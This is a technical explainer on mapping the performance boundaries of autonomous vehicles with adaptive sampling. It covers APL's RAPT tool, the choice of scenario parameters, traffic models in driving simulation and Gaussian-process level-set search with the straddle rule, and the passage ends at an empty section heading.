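# Mapping the performance boundaries of autonomous systems with adaptive sampling

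## Performance boundaries and why testers look for them

An autonomous vehicle runs on software that chooses its actions during a mission, within goals and rules that people set beforehand. People who approve such a vehicle want to know under which conditions it does its job and under which it fails. The difference is often small. An obstacle a few metres further east, or a later start on a stronger tide, can turn a completed mission into a collision. A performance boundary separates the conditions where the vehicle succeeds from those where it fails. Engineers look for these boundaries mostly in computer simulation, and many use adaptive sampling, in which the results of earlier runs determine which conditions to try next. One military tool of this kind is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), whose published results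 date from 2017 to 2019.

### Few live runs, many conditions

A live test needs a range, a crew and experts who know both the vehicle and its decision software. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) reports that US military ranges can run only a very limited number of live tests, while the vehicles they have to evaluate keep getting more complex. Test teams have usually responded by having experts write short scenarios by hand, each testing one behaviour.

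Testing behaviours separately misses what happens when they compete. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis that grew out of the RAPT programme, gives the example of an underwater vehicle on a covert survey. The vehicle must occasionally surface for a GPS fix, and it risks detection each time. Even if it does well in separate tests of surfacing and hiding, those tests may reveal little about a mission in which the two conflict. Testers also face a trade-off, because they may lose the vehicle in a scenario hard enough to be interesting.

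Simulation removes the risk, but there are still too many possible conditions to test them all. APL's 2017 test mission had three obstacles, each of which could move east or north, so six numbers described a scenario. Trying ten values for each number would give a million scenarios. Simulated missions can last several hours, and some autonomy software runs no faster than real time. At two hours a mission, a million runs would take a hundred machines more than two years, and six parameters is few for a real test.

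### One obstacle and four outcomes

Mullins introduces the basic terms with a mission that has only two parameters. An underwater vehicle leaves a launch point, travels to a goal waypoint and then heads for a recovery point. Only the position of a pentagonal obstacle in the area varies, so two coordinates describe a *scenario* completely. The *scenario space* is the set of all obstacle positions that the tester allows. (RAPT's papers call it the "state space" or "testing space".) A *run* is one execution of a scenario.

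Each run produces *scores*, which are measured outcomes. Here there are two, both yes or no, and together they define four *performance modes*, or distinct types of outcome:

| Reached the goal waypoint | Reached the recovery point | Performance mode |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | total success |
| yes | no | mission success only |
| no | yes | safety success only |
| no | no | total failure |

If the tester simulates many obstacle positions and colours each one by its mode, the result is a map with patches of up to four colours. The performance boundaries are the lines where patches meet. Two scenarios close together on opposite sides of a boundary form a *boundary pair*. Mullins identifies two boundaries on his map, one between total success and safety success only, and the other between total failure and safety success only.

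Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) give exact coordinates for a similar pair of scenarios in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*. The only difference between the two is the first coordinate of one obstacle, which is 0.80 in one scenario and 0.79 in the other. In one run, the vehicle hits an obstacle in a narrow channel. In the other, it avoids the collision, but the software then estimates that the way round is too long for the remaining fuel and turns the vehicle back towards the recovery point.

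The general definitions follow the same pattern. A scenario is a list of numbers $X = [x_1, \dots, x_n]$, with $n = 2$ in the example, and its scores form a second list $Y = [y_1, \dots, y_m]$. The *system under test*, which comprises the autonomy software and the simulated vehicle, acts as a function $F$ with $Y = F(X)$. The performance modes $P_1, P_2, \dots$ divide all possible score lists into classes that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Two scenarios $X_i$ and $X_j$ are a boundary pair when each is the other's closest neighbour in the opposite mode and

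$$F(X_i) \in P_a, \quad F(X_j) \in P_b, \quad a \neq b, \quad |X_i - X_j| < D_\varepsilon .$$

The threshold $D_\varepsilon$ sets the maximum distance that counts as close, and so the width of the boundary region. Distances are meaningful only after the tester rescales every parameter to run from 0 to 1, since otherwise a difference of one metre would count the same as a difference of one second.

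A tester observes only pairs of runs that bracket the boundary. At least one crossing lies between the runs at 0.79 and 0.80, and a closer pair would narrow the bracket. Closeness also helps with diagnosis. If two runs differ only in the obstacle's position, that difference explains the change. With a dozen or more parameters, the two runs usually differ a little in most of them, and the engineer has to work out which difference mattered.

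Modes are defined by scores, so the boundaries between them depend on the scores too. Four modes allow six types of boundary, one for each pair of modes, and a single type can occur in many separate parts of the scenario space. A tester who scores only overall success will miss a boundary in a lower-level score, such as the score for one waypoint, if overall success is the same on both sides. Adding scores reveals more boundaries but spreads a fixed number of runs over more of them, so Mullins and colleagues advise searching on a few scores and keeping the rest for later analysis.

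### What runs in the simulation

RAPT's simulations are "software in the loop", meaning they run the actual autonomy program and simulate the sea, the sensors and the vehicle's motion. The decisions therefore come from the real program, but the physics is only as accurate as the simulator's model.

The method treats that program as a black box. It passes in a scenario and reads the scores, without access to what happens in between. The alternative is white-box validation, in which engineers build a mathematical model of the software's decisions and check it for violations of the specification. This can produce proofs, but it requires a complete model of the decision-making, which makers of proprietary software may not allow. Black-box testing can't provide such proofs, but it works on nearly any system, including, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box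 Systems* (2023) notes, those with neural-network components.

When the number of runs is fixed, the simplest plan is a space-filling design, such as a Latin hypercube or a Sobol sequence, which spreads the runs evenly over the scenario space. The tester computes the design in advance from the parameter ranges and the number of runs, so results from early runs don't change where later ones go. The design wastes effort when the interesting part of the space is a thin strip, because most runs land outside it.

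Adaptive sampling uses a surrogate model to guess where the strip lies. The surrogate is a statistical model, fitted to the completed runs, that predicts the scores of scenarios nobody has run yet. A prediction takes a tiny fraction of the time of a simulated mission. RAPT's surrogate predicts a mission's outcome from its starting conditions, without reproducing the vehicle's moves along the way. Mullins and colleagues consider this an advantage because the model then has far fewer inputs and outputs to relate.

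### Mapping boundaries, hunting failures, estimating rates

Most research on testing autonomous systems as black boxes has had aims other than mapping boundaries. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers three of them: falsification, which searches for any one failure; most-likely failure analysis, which searches for the most probable failure; and failure probability estimation, which estimates how often the system will fail. In practice, the first two are both searches for a particular bad case.

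Such searches work by optimisation. The tester writes an objective function that measures how close a run came to failure, for instance by the distance between two passing aircraft, and an algorithm repeatedly changes the scenario to bring the system closer to failure. This can find a failure quickly, but according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), these methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Mullins makes the same criticism and adds that a good objective function is hard to write and fits only one vehicle and mission. He also doubts that decision software approaches failure gradually, since its behaviour tends to change abruptly.

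Estimating a failure rate requires something that a boundary search does without: a probability $p(X)$ for each scenario. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes two places to get one, expert knowledge and real-world data. The failure rate is then the total probability of all scenarios that fail,

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbf{1}[F(X)\ \text{is a failure}]\; p(X)\, dX ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

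A boundary map shows where that indicator switches but does not describe $p(X)$. Suppose a vehicle fails whenever the current exceeds some speed. The boundary stays at that speed whether such currents occur in the operating area once a year or every afternoon, but the failure rate differs enormously. A large failure region on the map therefore need not mean frequent failure.

These aims overlap. A complete map together with a trustworthy $p(X)$ would give the failure rate. The 2023 Bayesian method estimates the failure probability, finds failures in the process, and can then pick out the most likely. But all of these tasks treat failure as one class, so they miss a switch between two outcomes neither of which is a disaster, such as finishing the survey and abandoning it to save fuel. For an underwater vehicle, that may be the most important decision of the mission, and an engineer has to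 judge whether turning back was right in a given case. RAPT's designers chose to look for boundaries partly to catch such switches, whereas earlier searches had looked only for collisions.

### Why near-certain runs teach little

Mullins and colleagues argue for testing near performance boundaries because field tests are expensive and they see no sense in running one whose outcome is already certain. Mullins applies the same reasoning to simulation, where another run adds almost no information if the vehicle is almost sure to succeed or fail.

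Information theory gives a rough measure of this, although RAPT's papers do not use it for this purpose. A run with success probability $q$ provides an expected $-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ bits of information. This is one bit at $q = 0.5$ and about 0.08 bits at $q = 0.99$, so one run at an even-odds boundary provides about as much information as twelve runs where success is 99% likely. The comparison counts only what the tester learns about that one scenario. The 99% also comes from a simulator that may be wrong, which is the main objection to testing only near boundaries.

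Mullins extends the argument to worst-case testing, which means trying a vehicle under the harshest conditions available. A vehicle may fail at the extreme for an obvious reason and also fail in the middle of the range, where two goals conflict. Worst-case testing would miss the failure in the middle.

Boundary cases have further uses. A developer can compare the two scenarios in a pair to see which approach angle or obstacle layout makes the software fail. A range planner can use the same pair to keep the real vehicle away from that layout. Scenarios near a boundary are also the most sensitive to changes in the system, so rerunning them after a software update is an efficient way to check whether the update changed the vehicle's behaviour.

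### RAPT's origin and workflow

APL developed RAPT with money from the Test Resource Management Center (TRMC), a Pentagon office that invests in test ranges and test technology. Mullins, who had a lead role in the project while writing his thesis at the University of Maryland, gives the contract as W900KK-14-C-0004. Test engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center's Keyport division helped design a realistic mission for RAPT. The team said it aimed to cover air, ground and maritime vehicles, but the RAPT missions in its papers are underwater ones. TRMC has remained interested in the field. Its 2023 briefing *JMETC 101* lists autonomous systems and artificial intelligence among the office's strategic investment portfolios, though the list does not mention RAPT.

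The workflow has four steps:

1. The test engineer defines the mission in configuration files. One set gives the parameters that may vary, with their ranges: obstacle positions, start time, the length of a time window. Another gives the scores.
2. A simulation manager converts scenarios into files that the simulator can read, sends them in batches to a computing cluster, and collects and scores the finished runs. The scenarios in the opening batch are random.
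3. The adaptive search fits its surrogate model to all the scores so far and selects the next batch, with a preference for places where outcomes vary and few runs have yet landed. The new batch goes back to the simulation manager, and the cycle repeats until the budget of runs is gone.
4. Boundary identification sorts the runs into performance modes, matches neighbours from different modes into boundary pairs, and ranks the scenarios by their distance from the nearest boundary.

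The engineer receives the ranked scenarios and the pairs, grouped by type of transition, and uses them to plan live tests, as APL did for a demonstration with a real vehicle at Keyport in 2017. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) presents the search and the grouping as a general method for autonomous systems. The method is general only from step two onward, because a person who knows the vehicle and the mission supplies the files in step one. If that person holds the tidal current constant, the search cannot find a boundary that depends on it, however many runs it makes.

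## Choosing which scenario parameters to vary

A search can find only the failures that its parameters can produce, so its results depend heavily on the person who writes the configuration files. That person decides which elements of the mission to vary and how widely, what to hold fixed, how other moving objects will behave, and which combinations to reject as invalid.

*A Survey of Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Wang, Ma and Lai, 2024) describes three levels of scenario used in testing road vehicles. A functional scenario describes a situation in a sentence, such as one vehicle overtaking another on a curved highway in the rain. A logical scenario turns that sentence into parameters with ranges, such as the speeds of the two vehicles and the curvature of the road. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a value, so a simulator can run it. A scenario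 space is a logical scenario, and search algorithms select concrete scenarios from it. People usually write the logical scenario themselves, and according to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), they generally do so without drawing directly on crash records.

### RAPT's eighteen parameters, and then thirteen

For its large simulation study, the RAPT team gave an underwater vehicle three survey areas to visit, a zone where it had to surface and transmit within a time window, and a recovery point. It had to avoid obstacles and a no-go region on the way. The team then revised this mission for the live demonstration at Keyport in November 2017. Mullins lists the parameters of both versions:

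| Element | Parameters in the simulation study | Parameters in the field-test version | Range in the simulation study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start time | 1 | 1 | midnight to noon |
| Transmission window: opening and length | 2 | 2 | opens 30 to 60 minutes after the start, lasts 30 to 60 minutes |
| Position of the transmission area | 2 | 2 | western half of the operating area |
| Position of the no-go region | 2 | 2 | south-eastern quadrant |
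| Positions of two large barriers | 4 | 4, as no-go areas | within 400 metres of the north-south centre line |
| Positions of three minor obstacles | 6 | 0 | anywhere in the operating area |
| Order of priority of the survey areas | 1 | 1 | all six orders |
| Starting battery charge | 0 | 1 | did not vary |
| Total | 18 | 13 | |

The range chosen for each parameter limits what the runs can show. The no-go region never leaves the south-eastern quadrant, so no run shows what the vehicle does when one blocks its way in the north-west. The team included start time to bring in the tide. The simulated current swung between 3 m/s towards the north-east and 3 m/s towards the south-west, and the vehicle's top speed was also 3 m/s, so at the peaks it could make no headway straight into the current. Start time therefore had a strong effect, but it could only produce the currents in the tide file, which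 included no strong current towards the north-west. Varying the current's speed and direction would have taken two parameters instead of one, but the team could then have looked up any measured current on the finished map. That would have helped at Keyport, where the real currents bore almost no relation to the tide files.

The team removed the three small obstacles after a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strongly each parameter affects the scores. The obstacles did not change the vehicle's behaviour often enough to justify six parameters. But the analysis averages over the whole scenario space, so it can miss a rare combination that matters. Suppose a small obstacle causes trouble only when it closes the gap beside a barrier, which requires the obstacle to sit in a particular 1% of the area while the barrier sits in a particular 5% of its range. With three such obstacles, about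 1,500 scenarios in a million would contain this combination, and the obstacles would still rank near the bottom in the analysis. Without them, the search cannot find any failure that requires both a small obstacle and a large one. Dropping the six parameters was probably still the right choice for a search with 150,000 runs, but only the larger simulation study can now reveal such failures.

Starting battery charge was the only parameter added, and varying it makes energy shortages, and therefore failures, easy to produce. In the simulation study, the vehicle could run short of energy only if its route or the current drained the battery. Shortages also affected safety, because at critical battery levels the behaviour that took the vehicle home overrode the one that kept it out of no-go areas. In the field-test data, the starting charge and the timing of the transmission window were the main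 influences on whether the vehicle completed its mission.

The other changes came from the range and the hardware. To keep each live run under 30 minutes, the team shrank the operating area and moved everything closer together. The vehicle then completed its mission objectives in 93% of the simulated runs, but still broke a safety rule in 57% of them. Mullins attributes the high completion rate to the smaller area, where obstacles and current put less stress on the vehicle. Failures that need time to develop, such as a position estimate drifting over hours under water, became rare or impossible.

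The large barriers became no-go areas because the team had no practical way to put large obstacles in the water, and the vehicle, an OceanServer Iver2, had no sonar to detect them. The team modified the simulation and the autonomy software so that a simulated sonar detected the no-go areas as if they were solid. With this set-up, testers could still find failures caused by turning too late for the sensor's range, but not failures caused by a real sonar missing an echo or reporting one that isn't there. The change also meant that the live runs tested a slightly different program from the one in the simulation study. However, a run could continue after the vehicle had entered a no-go area, so the testers could see what it did next.

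### How a range decides what is near a boundary

In the field-test data, a vehicle that started with more than 16% of its battery nearly always completed the mission, unless the transmission window closed too early. If we treat 16% as a sharp boundary and count runs that start between 14% and 18% as near it, then spreading runs evenly over starting charges from 0 to 100% puts 4% of them near the boundary. With a range of 10 to 30%, the share is 20%. With a range of 20 to 100%, it is zero, and no run would fail for lack of charge.

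Varying a parameter over a narrow range around the performance boundary is efficient, but the tester has to know roughly where the boundary is. Adaptive sampling reduces the number of runs needed to cover a wide range, although the early runs still have to come close enough to the boundary to detect it.

Because every parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the width that the threshold $D_\varepsilon$ allows for a boundary pair depends on the parameter's original range. A threshold of 0.02 is two percentage points of charge on a range of 0 to 100%, but 0.4 points on a range of 10 to 30%. Boundary widths from two studies are therefore comparable only if the ranges match.

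Rescaling also changes which scenarios count as neighbours. Take two parameters from the simulation study, a barrier's east-west position (a span of 800 metres) and the start time (a span of 12 hours). Imagine one successful run, A, and two failures, B and C. Now suppose the tester narrows the barrier's span to 400 metres, 200 on either side of the centre line:

| Run | Barrier position | Start | Outcome | Distance from A, 800-metre span | Distance from A, 400-metre span |
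|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | centre line | 06:00 | success | | |
| B | 80 metres east | 06:00 | failure | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| C | centre line | 07:30 | failure | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With the wider span, A forms a boundary pair with B, and an engineer comparing the two runs will look at the barrier. With the narrower span, A pairs with C, and the engineer will look at the tide. The vehicle behaved identically in both analyses. RAPT's search reduces this problem by stretching each axis according to its estimated importance, but it estimates importance from the same runs.

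Parameters without a natural order are harder to handle, because numbering their values creates distances that mean nothing. If the tester numbers the six possible sequences of survey areas from 1 to 6 and rescales to the range 0 to 1, sequences 1 and 2 are 0.2 apart and sequences 1 and 6 are 1.0 apart. It is safer to search each sequence separately, which splits the budget six ways, or to treat any two different sequences as equally far apart.

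### The same robot in three sets of coordinates

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, measured how much the way a scenario is described affects what testing finds. Their surgical robot withdraws a needle from an eye, and the shaft must always pass through a small entry port. Each scenario is a starting position for the needle, which they described in three ways: as the x, y and z coordinates of the tip; as two shaft angles and the insertion depth; and in coordinates learned by principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that summarises data with fewer numbers. They kept the robot, simulator and rules for passing the same, and did 18,412 valid random runs with each description.

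| Coordinates | Valid candidates | Failures | Failure patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z of the tip | 4.79% | 943 | 1 |
| Two angles and depth | 100% | 624 | 6 |
| Learned by PCA | 24.51% | 409 | 1 |

The same controller failed in 2.2% to 5.1% of runs, depending on how the testers expressed the starting position. The failure rate therefore depends on the sampling as well as the robot.

A pattern here is the sequence of zones that the needle tip passed through before its first violation. The contrast between six patterns in angles and depth and one in x, y and z rests on only 15 runs, which supplied the five extra patterns. The other 609 of the 624 failures in angles and depth followed the same pattern as all 943 in x, y and z. Sampling in x, y and z can reach at least some of the extra patterns, because an evenly spaced grid in those coordinates found two, with one run each, but random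 draws rarely land there. One possible reason is that points spread evenly through a volume crowd towards the deep end of a cone. For any direction of the shaft, only about 0.1% of them fall in the shallowest tenth of the depth, compared with 10% if the tester draws the depth itself evenly.

The rejected candidates took little time because Jiang and colleagues checked validity before simulation. Generating all the x, y, z cases took about 12 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for angles and depth. Invalid candidates waste much more time when a tester discovers they are invalid only by running a long mission.

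### Other vehicles that follow a script, and others that react

Only the vehicle and the water moved in RAPT's missions. On a road, other drivers' behaviour is the largest part of the scenario, and the tester has to find a way to describe it with parameters.

Klischat and Althoff, in *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms*, start from a traffic scene in which every other car already has a planned path. Three numbers per car modify it: a shift in position $p_s$, a change in initial speed $p_v$ and a constant extra acceleration $p_a$. If $\hat{s}(t)$ is the car's original position along its lane, the new position is

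$$s(t) = \hat{s}(t) + p_s + p_v t + \tfrac{1}{2} p_a t^2 .$$

At an intersection with three other cars, this gives nine parameters. The algorithm chooses their values and narrows their ranges based on how difficult the situation is. It measures difficulty by the drivable area, which is the road surface the tested vehicle can still reach without crashing. The tester sets a target fraction $\gamma$ of the drivable area on an empty road, and an evolutionary search looks for parameter values that come close to it. The algorithm also removes positions from which a car could never touch the drivable area. In the intersection example, the algorithm produced a scenario in which a car from the left ignores the right of way, so the tested vehicle has to brake hard or swerve right.

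RAPT's coordinates do not measure difficulty in this way, and the engineer sets their ranges by hand. The drivable area depends on the road and the traffic but not on the software under test, so engineers can use one set of scenarios to compare several motion planners (the programs that choose a vehicle's path). For the same reason, they cannot use the drivable area to locate one planner's performance boundary. A planner with a bug may fail in a wide-open scene, a type of scene this search avoids.

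The other cars in this method follow their modified paths whatever the tested vehicle does, and replayed traffic has the same defect. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that replay produced many collisions once the tested vehicle departed from the recording, and that learned traffic models reduced them substantially. Some of the failures in such a test therefore happen because the other cars don't react to the tested vehicle.

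A common remedy is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets each car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) argues that IDM cars cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, and that their passive behaviour can hide a planner's weaknesses and distort rankings. On one set of scenes in *nuPlan-R* (2025), a benchmark that replaces IDM cars with learned ones, a drive that follows the recorded human path scored 75.86 among IDM cars and 94.25 among learned ones. A learned planner rose from 83.21 to 88.46, while a planner that itself uses IDM fell slightly, from 72.42 to 70.75. Part of this shift may come from the scoring. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that some of the benchmark's rules reward closeness to the human recording, which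 penalises planners that do not imitate people.

When other drivers react to the vehicle, their behavior becomes part of the function $F$. The parameters describe only how the scene begins and perhaps how cautious the drivers are, so the boundary depends on both the vehicle and the traffic model. Replacing the traffic model can move the boundary even if the vehicle hasn't changed. Scripted traffic at least repeats exactly. Wang and colleagues find that adaptive traffic is more realistic, but it is harder to interpret, needs more computing and still shows limited variety.

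Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *Dynasto*. They trained one car by reinforcement learning to provoke collisions with another on a two-lane highway, with both cars always starting at 25 m/s. They then replayed its recorded actions while a genetic algorithm varied eleven starting parameters, including lanes, headings and speeds from 20 to 29 m/s. Within the same budget, this found 60 to 70% more valid failures than the trained car alone. So even a trained adversary can miss failures when the starting conditions are fixed or narrow. The percentage may not carry over to denser traffic, because the adversary doesn't react during replay and the simulator is a simple two-dimensional one with a single other car.

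### Which combinations to reject

Some parameter settings produce invalid tests, for example by placing an obstacle on top of the recovery point. Mullins removed invalid runs, keeping 850,000 of a million from a space-filling design and 883,000 of a million adaptive runs. For the field test, 123,000 of 150,000 runs were usable, though some of the losses came from faults on the computing cluster.

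Removing invalid scenarios leaves gaps in the data that can be mistaken for findings. On a heat map of the no-go area positions that caused the most collisions, for example, the waypoints appear as cool spots because scenarios with a no-go area on top of a waypoint counted as invalid and were left out. A search that favours thinly sampled places could also waste runs on these gaps if they aren't marked as invalid. RAPT's figures show no sign of this, since the adaptive search lost a smaller share of its runs than the space-filling design did.

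The rejected cases can also be worth testing. One of the decisions the team took to Keyport was when the vehicle gives up on a waypoint because a no-go area is too close. The extreme case is an area that completely covers the waypoint, which a mission planner could create by mistake. Rejecting that case means nobody learns whether the vehicle turns back or enters the area.

With moving traffic, a scenario may run perfectly well and still be unfair. If another car cuts in a metre ahead at full speed, the crash says little about the tested vehicle. Humeniuk and colleagues count a collision as valid only if the other car left a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. With the other car in front at speed $v_l$, the tested vehicle behind at speed $v_f$, and both able to brake at rate $b$, the distance is

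$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2b} + v_f\,\tau + d_{\min},$$

where $\tau$ is the reaction time and $d_{\min}$ a minimum gap. They set $b = 5$ m/s², $\tau = 0.2$ seconds and $d_{\min} = 5$ metres. At 25 m/s for both cars, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the assumed reaction time were one second, it would be 30 metres, and every crash after a cut-in at 20 metres would change from the tested vehicle's fault to the other car's. A tester should report these constants along with the failure count.

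Testers can also repair an invalid scenario. When two cars other than the one under test would collide, Klischat and Althoff move the parameters to the nearest setting that avoids the collision. Repair keeps more scenarios usable, but it concentrates them along the edge of the valid region.

### Learned scenario spaces and scenarios from text

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) describes STRIVE, a system that replaces hand-picked parameters with learned ones. A neural network trained on recorded traffic compresses each car's future motion into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and can turn the vector back into a path. STRIVE starts from a real scene and adjusts all the cars' vectors until one car hits the tested vehicle, penalizing vectors to which the network assigns low probability. It then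 searches for a path the tested vehicle could have taken to avoid the crash, and discards the scenario if it finds none.

With a learned space, nobody has to decide beforehand which car will cause trouble or how. But the space reflects the gaps in its data. The recorded traffic contained no collisions, so a strong penalty on unlikely motion made crashes hard to produce, and the team had to relax it for the car closest to hitting the tested vehicle. Latent vectors are also poorly suited to boundary mapping, because two neighbouring points may differ by 0.01 in a number that doesn't correspond to any speed or distance, which gives an engineer little help with diagnosis.

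Recent work uses language models to write the scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) justifies this by the considerable effort needed to find the parameters that describe a whole system, its surroundings and its tasks. *PlannerForge* (2026) lists generators that start from plain-language prompts, traffic rules or driving logs. Their output needs checking because language models produce syntax errors and invent details missing from the description, according to *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026). In that pipeline, the model fills in a fixed form, and a later step builds the scenario from it.

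*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft a formal specification from a description, and a generator produces the traffic only if a type checker accepts the specification. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that public driving data can express. As it stands, it cannot produce the other five, or any type that the data cannot express.

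A boundary search needs numbers, ranges and a distance between scenarios, none of which a description in words provides. A tester can still use a catalogue of known failures, like the one Zeng and colleagues used, to find gaps in a list of parameters by checking whether any setting could produce each type of failure. For example, no setting of RAPT's thirteen parameters could produce a collision with a passing ship.

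## Locating a threshold with a Gaussian-process model

After the tester has fixed the parameters and their ranges, a program has to choose which scenarios to run. The choice is easiest to analyse when each run produces one numerical score with a pass mark, such as the fuel left at the recovery point and the reserve that the range requires. The scenarios that score above the mark form a *level set*, and the edge of that set is the performance boundary. *Level-set estimation* is the problem of finding the edge with few runs. The usual solution repeats a short cycle:

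1. The tester runs a small opening batch, spread over the scenario space.
2. The program fits a Gaussian process to the scores. This surrogate model gives every scenario a predicted score (the mean) and a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is.
3. For many candidate scenarios that nobody has run, the program compares both numbers with the threshold.
4. The simulator runs the candidate whose side of the threshold is most in doubt.
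5. The program adds the new score, refits the model and returns to step 3, until the budget runs out or a stopping rule ends the search.

Bingham, Ranjan and Welch (2016), in *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours*, cite a rule of thumb of ten runs per parameter for the opening batch, which comes to 130 runs for the thirteen parameters of RAPT's field-test mission. Huang, El Hami and Radi (2016), in *Overview of Structural Reliability Analysis Methods*, describe a method that starts with $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ runs for $n$ parameters, enough to fit a quadratic surface. For thirteen parameters, that is 105 runs.

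### How the model predicts a score

A Gaussian process treats the scores of all scenarios as random quantities that follow a joint normal distribution. Its *kernel* is a formula for how strongly the scores of two scenarios correlate, given the distance between them. Bingham and colleagues use a common form:

$$R(X, X') = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \theta_j\,|x_j - x'_j|^{p_j}\Big).$$

A large $\theta_j$ means that the score changes quickly along parameter $j$. The exponent $p_j$ lies between 1 and 2, and a larger value means a smoother score. The program estimates both from the completed runs.

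Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the list of observed scores, $K$ the table of kernel values between every two completed runs, and $\mathbf{k}$ the list of kernel values between a new scenario $X$ and each completed run. If the average score is zero before any runs, the prediction for $X$ has mean and variance

$$\mu(X) = \mathbf{k}^T K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(X) = k(X,X) - \mathbf{k}^T K^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

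The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores. Nearby runs get more weight, and the factor $K^{-1}$ reduces the weight of runs that largely duplicate each other. The variance is its value before any runs, $k(X,X)$, minus the part that the completed runs explain. If the simulator always returns the same score for the same scenario, the variance at a completed run is zero. Noisy scores need an extra term. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018) compares models and selection rules for noisy scores in one to six dimensions.

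Suppose the variance before any runs is 1. One run scored 0.6, and its correlation with a candidate is 0.8. The candidate's predicted mean is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so $\sigma$ is 0.6. A second run, equally far from the candidate on the opposite side, then scores −0.4. With $p_j = 2$, the two runs correlate at 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and each gets a weight of 0.57. The mean falls to 0.11 and $\sigma$ to 0.30.

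The variance formula does not include the observed scores, so unless the program re-estimates the kernel, the second run lowers $\sigma$ to 0.30 whatever its score. This helps when a cluster runs scenarios in batches, but it is a problem when the score jumps.

### The straddle rule

In *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005) wanted a rule for choosing the next run and started from two simpler ones. The first picks the candidate that the model is most likely to put on the wrong side of the threshold. Once it finds a point on the boundary, it keeps sampling there and ignores the rest of the space. The second picks the candidate with the largest variance, so it spreads runs over the whole space, even far from any boundary.

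Their *straddle* rule combines closeness and uncertainty. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the model's 95% interval for a score runs from $\mu - 1.96\sigma$ to $\mu + 1.96\sigma$. If the threshold $t$ lies inside this interval, the side is in doubt, and the distance from $t$ to the nearer end of the interval measures how much. That distance is

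$$\min(\mu + 1.96\sigma - t,\; t - \mu + 1.96\sigma) = 1.96\,\sigma - |\mu - t| .$$

The program runs the candidate with the highest value. Suppose the threshold is 0 and there are three candidates. The first has mean 0.1 and $\sigma$ 0.1, so its value is 0.196 − 0.1 = 0.096. The second has mean 0.8 and $\sigma$ 0.5, so its value is 0.98 − 0.8 = 0.18, and the program runs it first although its mean is eight times as far from the threshold as the first candidate's. The third has mean 0.05 and $\sigma$ 0.02. Its value is about −0.011, which is negative because its whole interval lies above zero, so the program does not run it even though its mean is the closest to the threshold.

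Bryan and colleagues counted the runs that each rule needed before the model put 99% of test points on the correct side, or 95% for a function of four parameters:

| Rule for the next run | Smooth function, 2 parameters | Function with jumps, 2 parameters | Smooth function, 4 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Most likely on the wrong side | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
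| Largest variance | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Chance of wrong side × standard deviation | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

The straddle rule needed about a sixth as many runs as random selection on the smooth function of two parameters, and about a fifth as many on the one with four. It did no better than multiplying the probability that the model puts a point on the wrong side of the threshold by the model's standard deviation there; the differences were within the spread of repeated trials. Any sensible rule that combines closeness to the threshold with uncertainty seems to give most of the benefit.

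The program draws new random candidates each time it chooses a run, because a fixed grid can miss a region that falls between grid points. Cutting the candidates from 1,000 to 31 raised the straddle count on the two-parameter function only from 106 to 123. Bryan and colleagues also applied the rule to a cosmology simulator with seven parameters, where choosing a run from 2,000 candidates took about 20 seconds and the run itself took about three minutes.

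### Sorting scenarios into above, below and undecided

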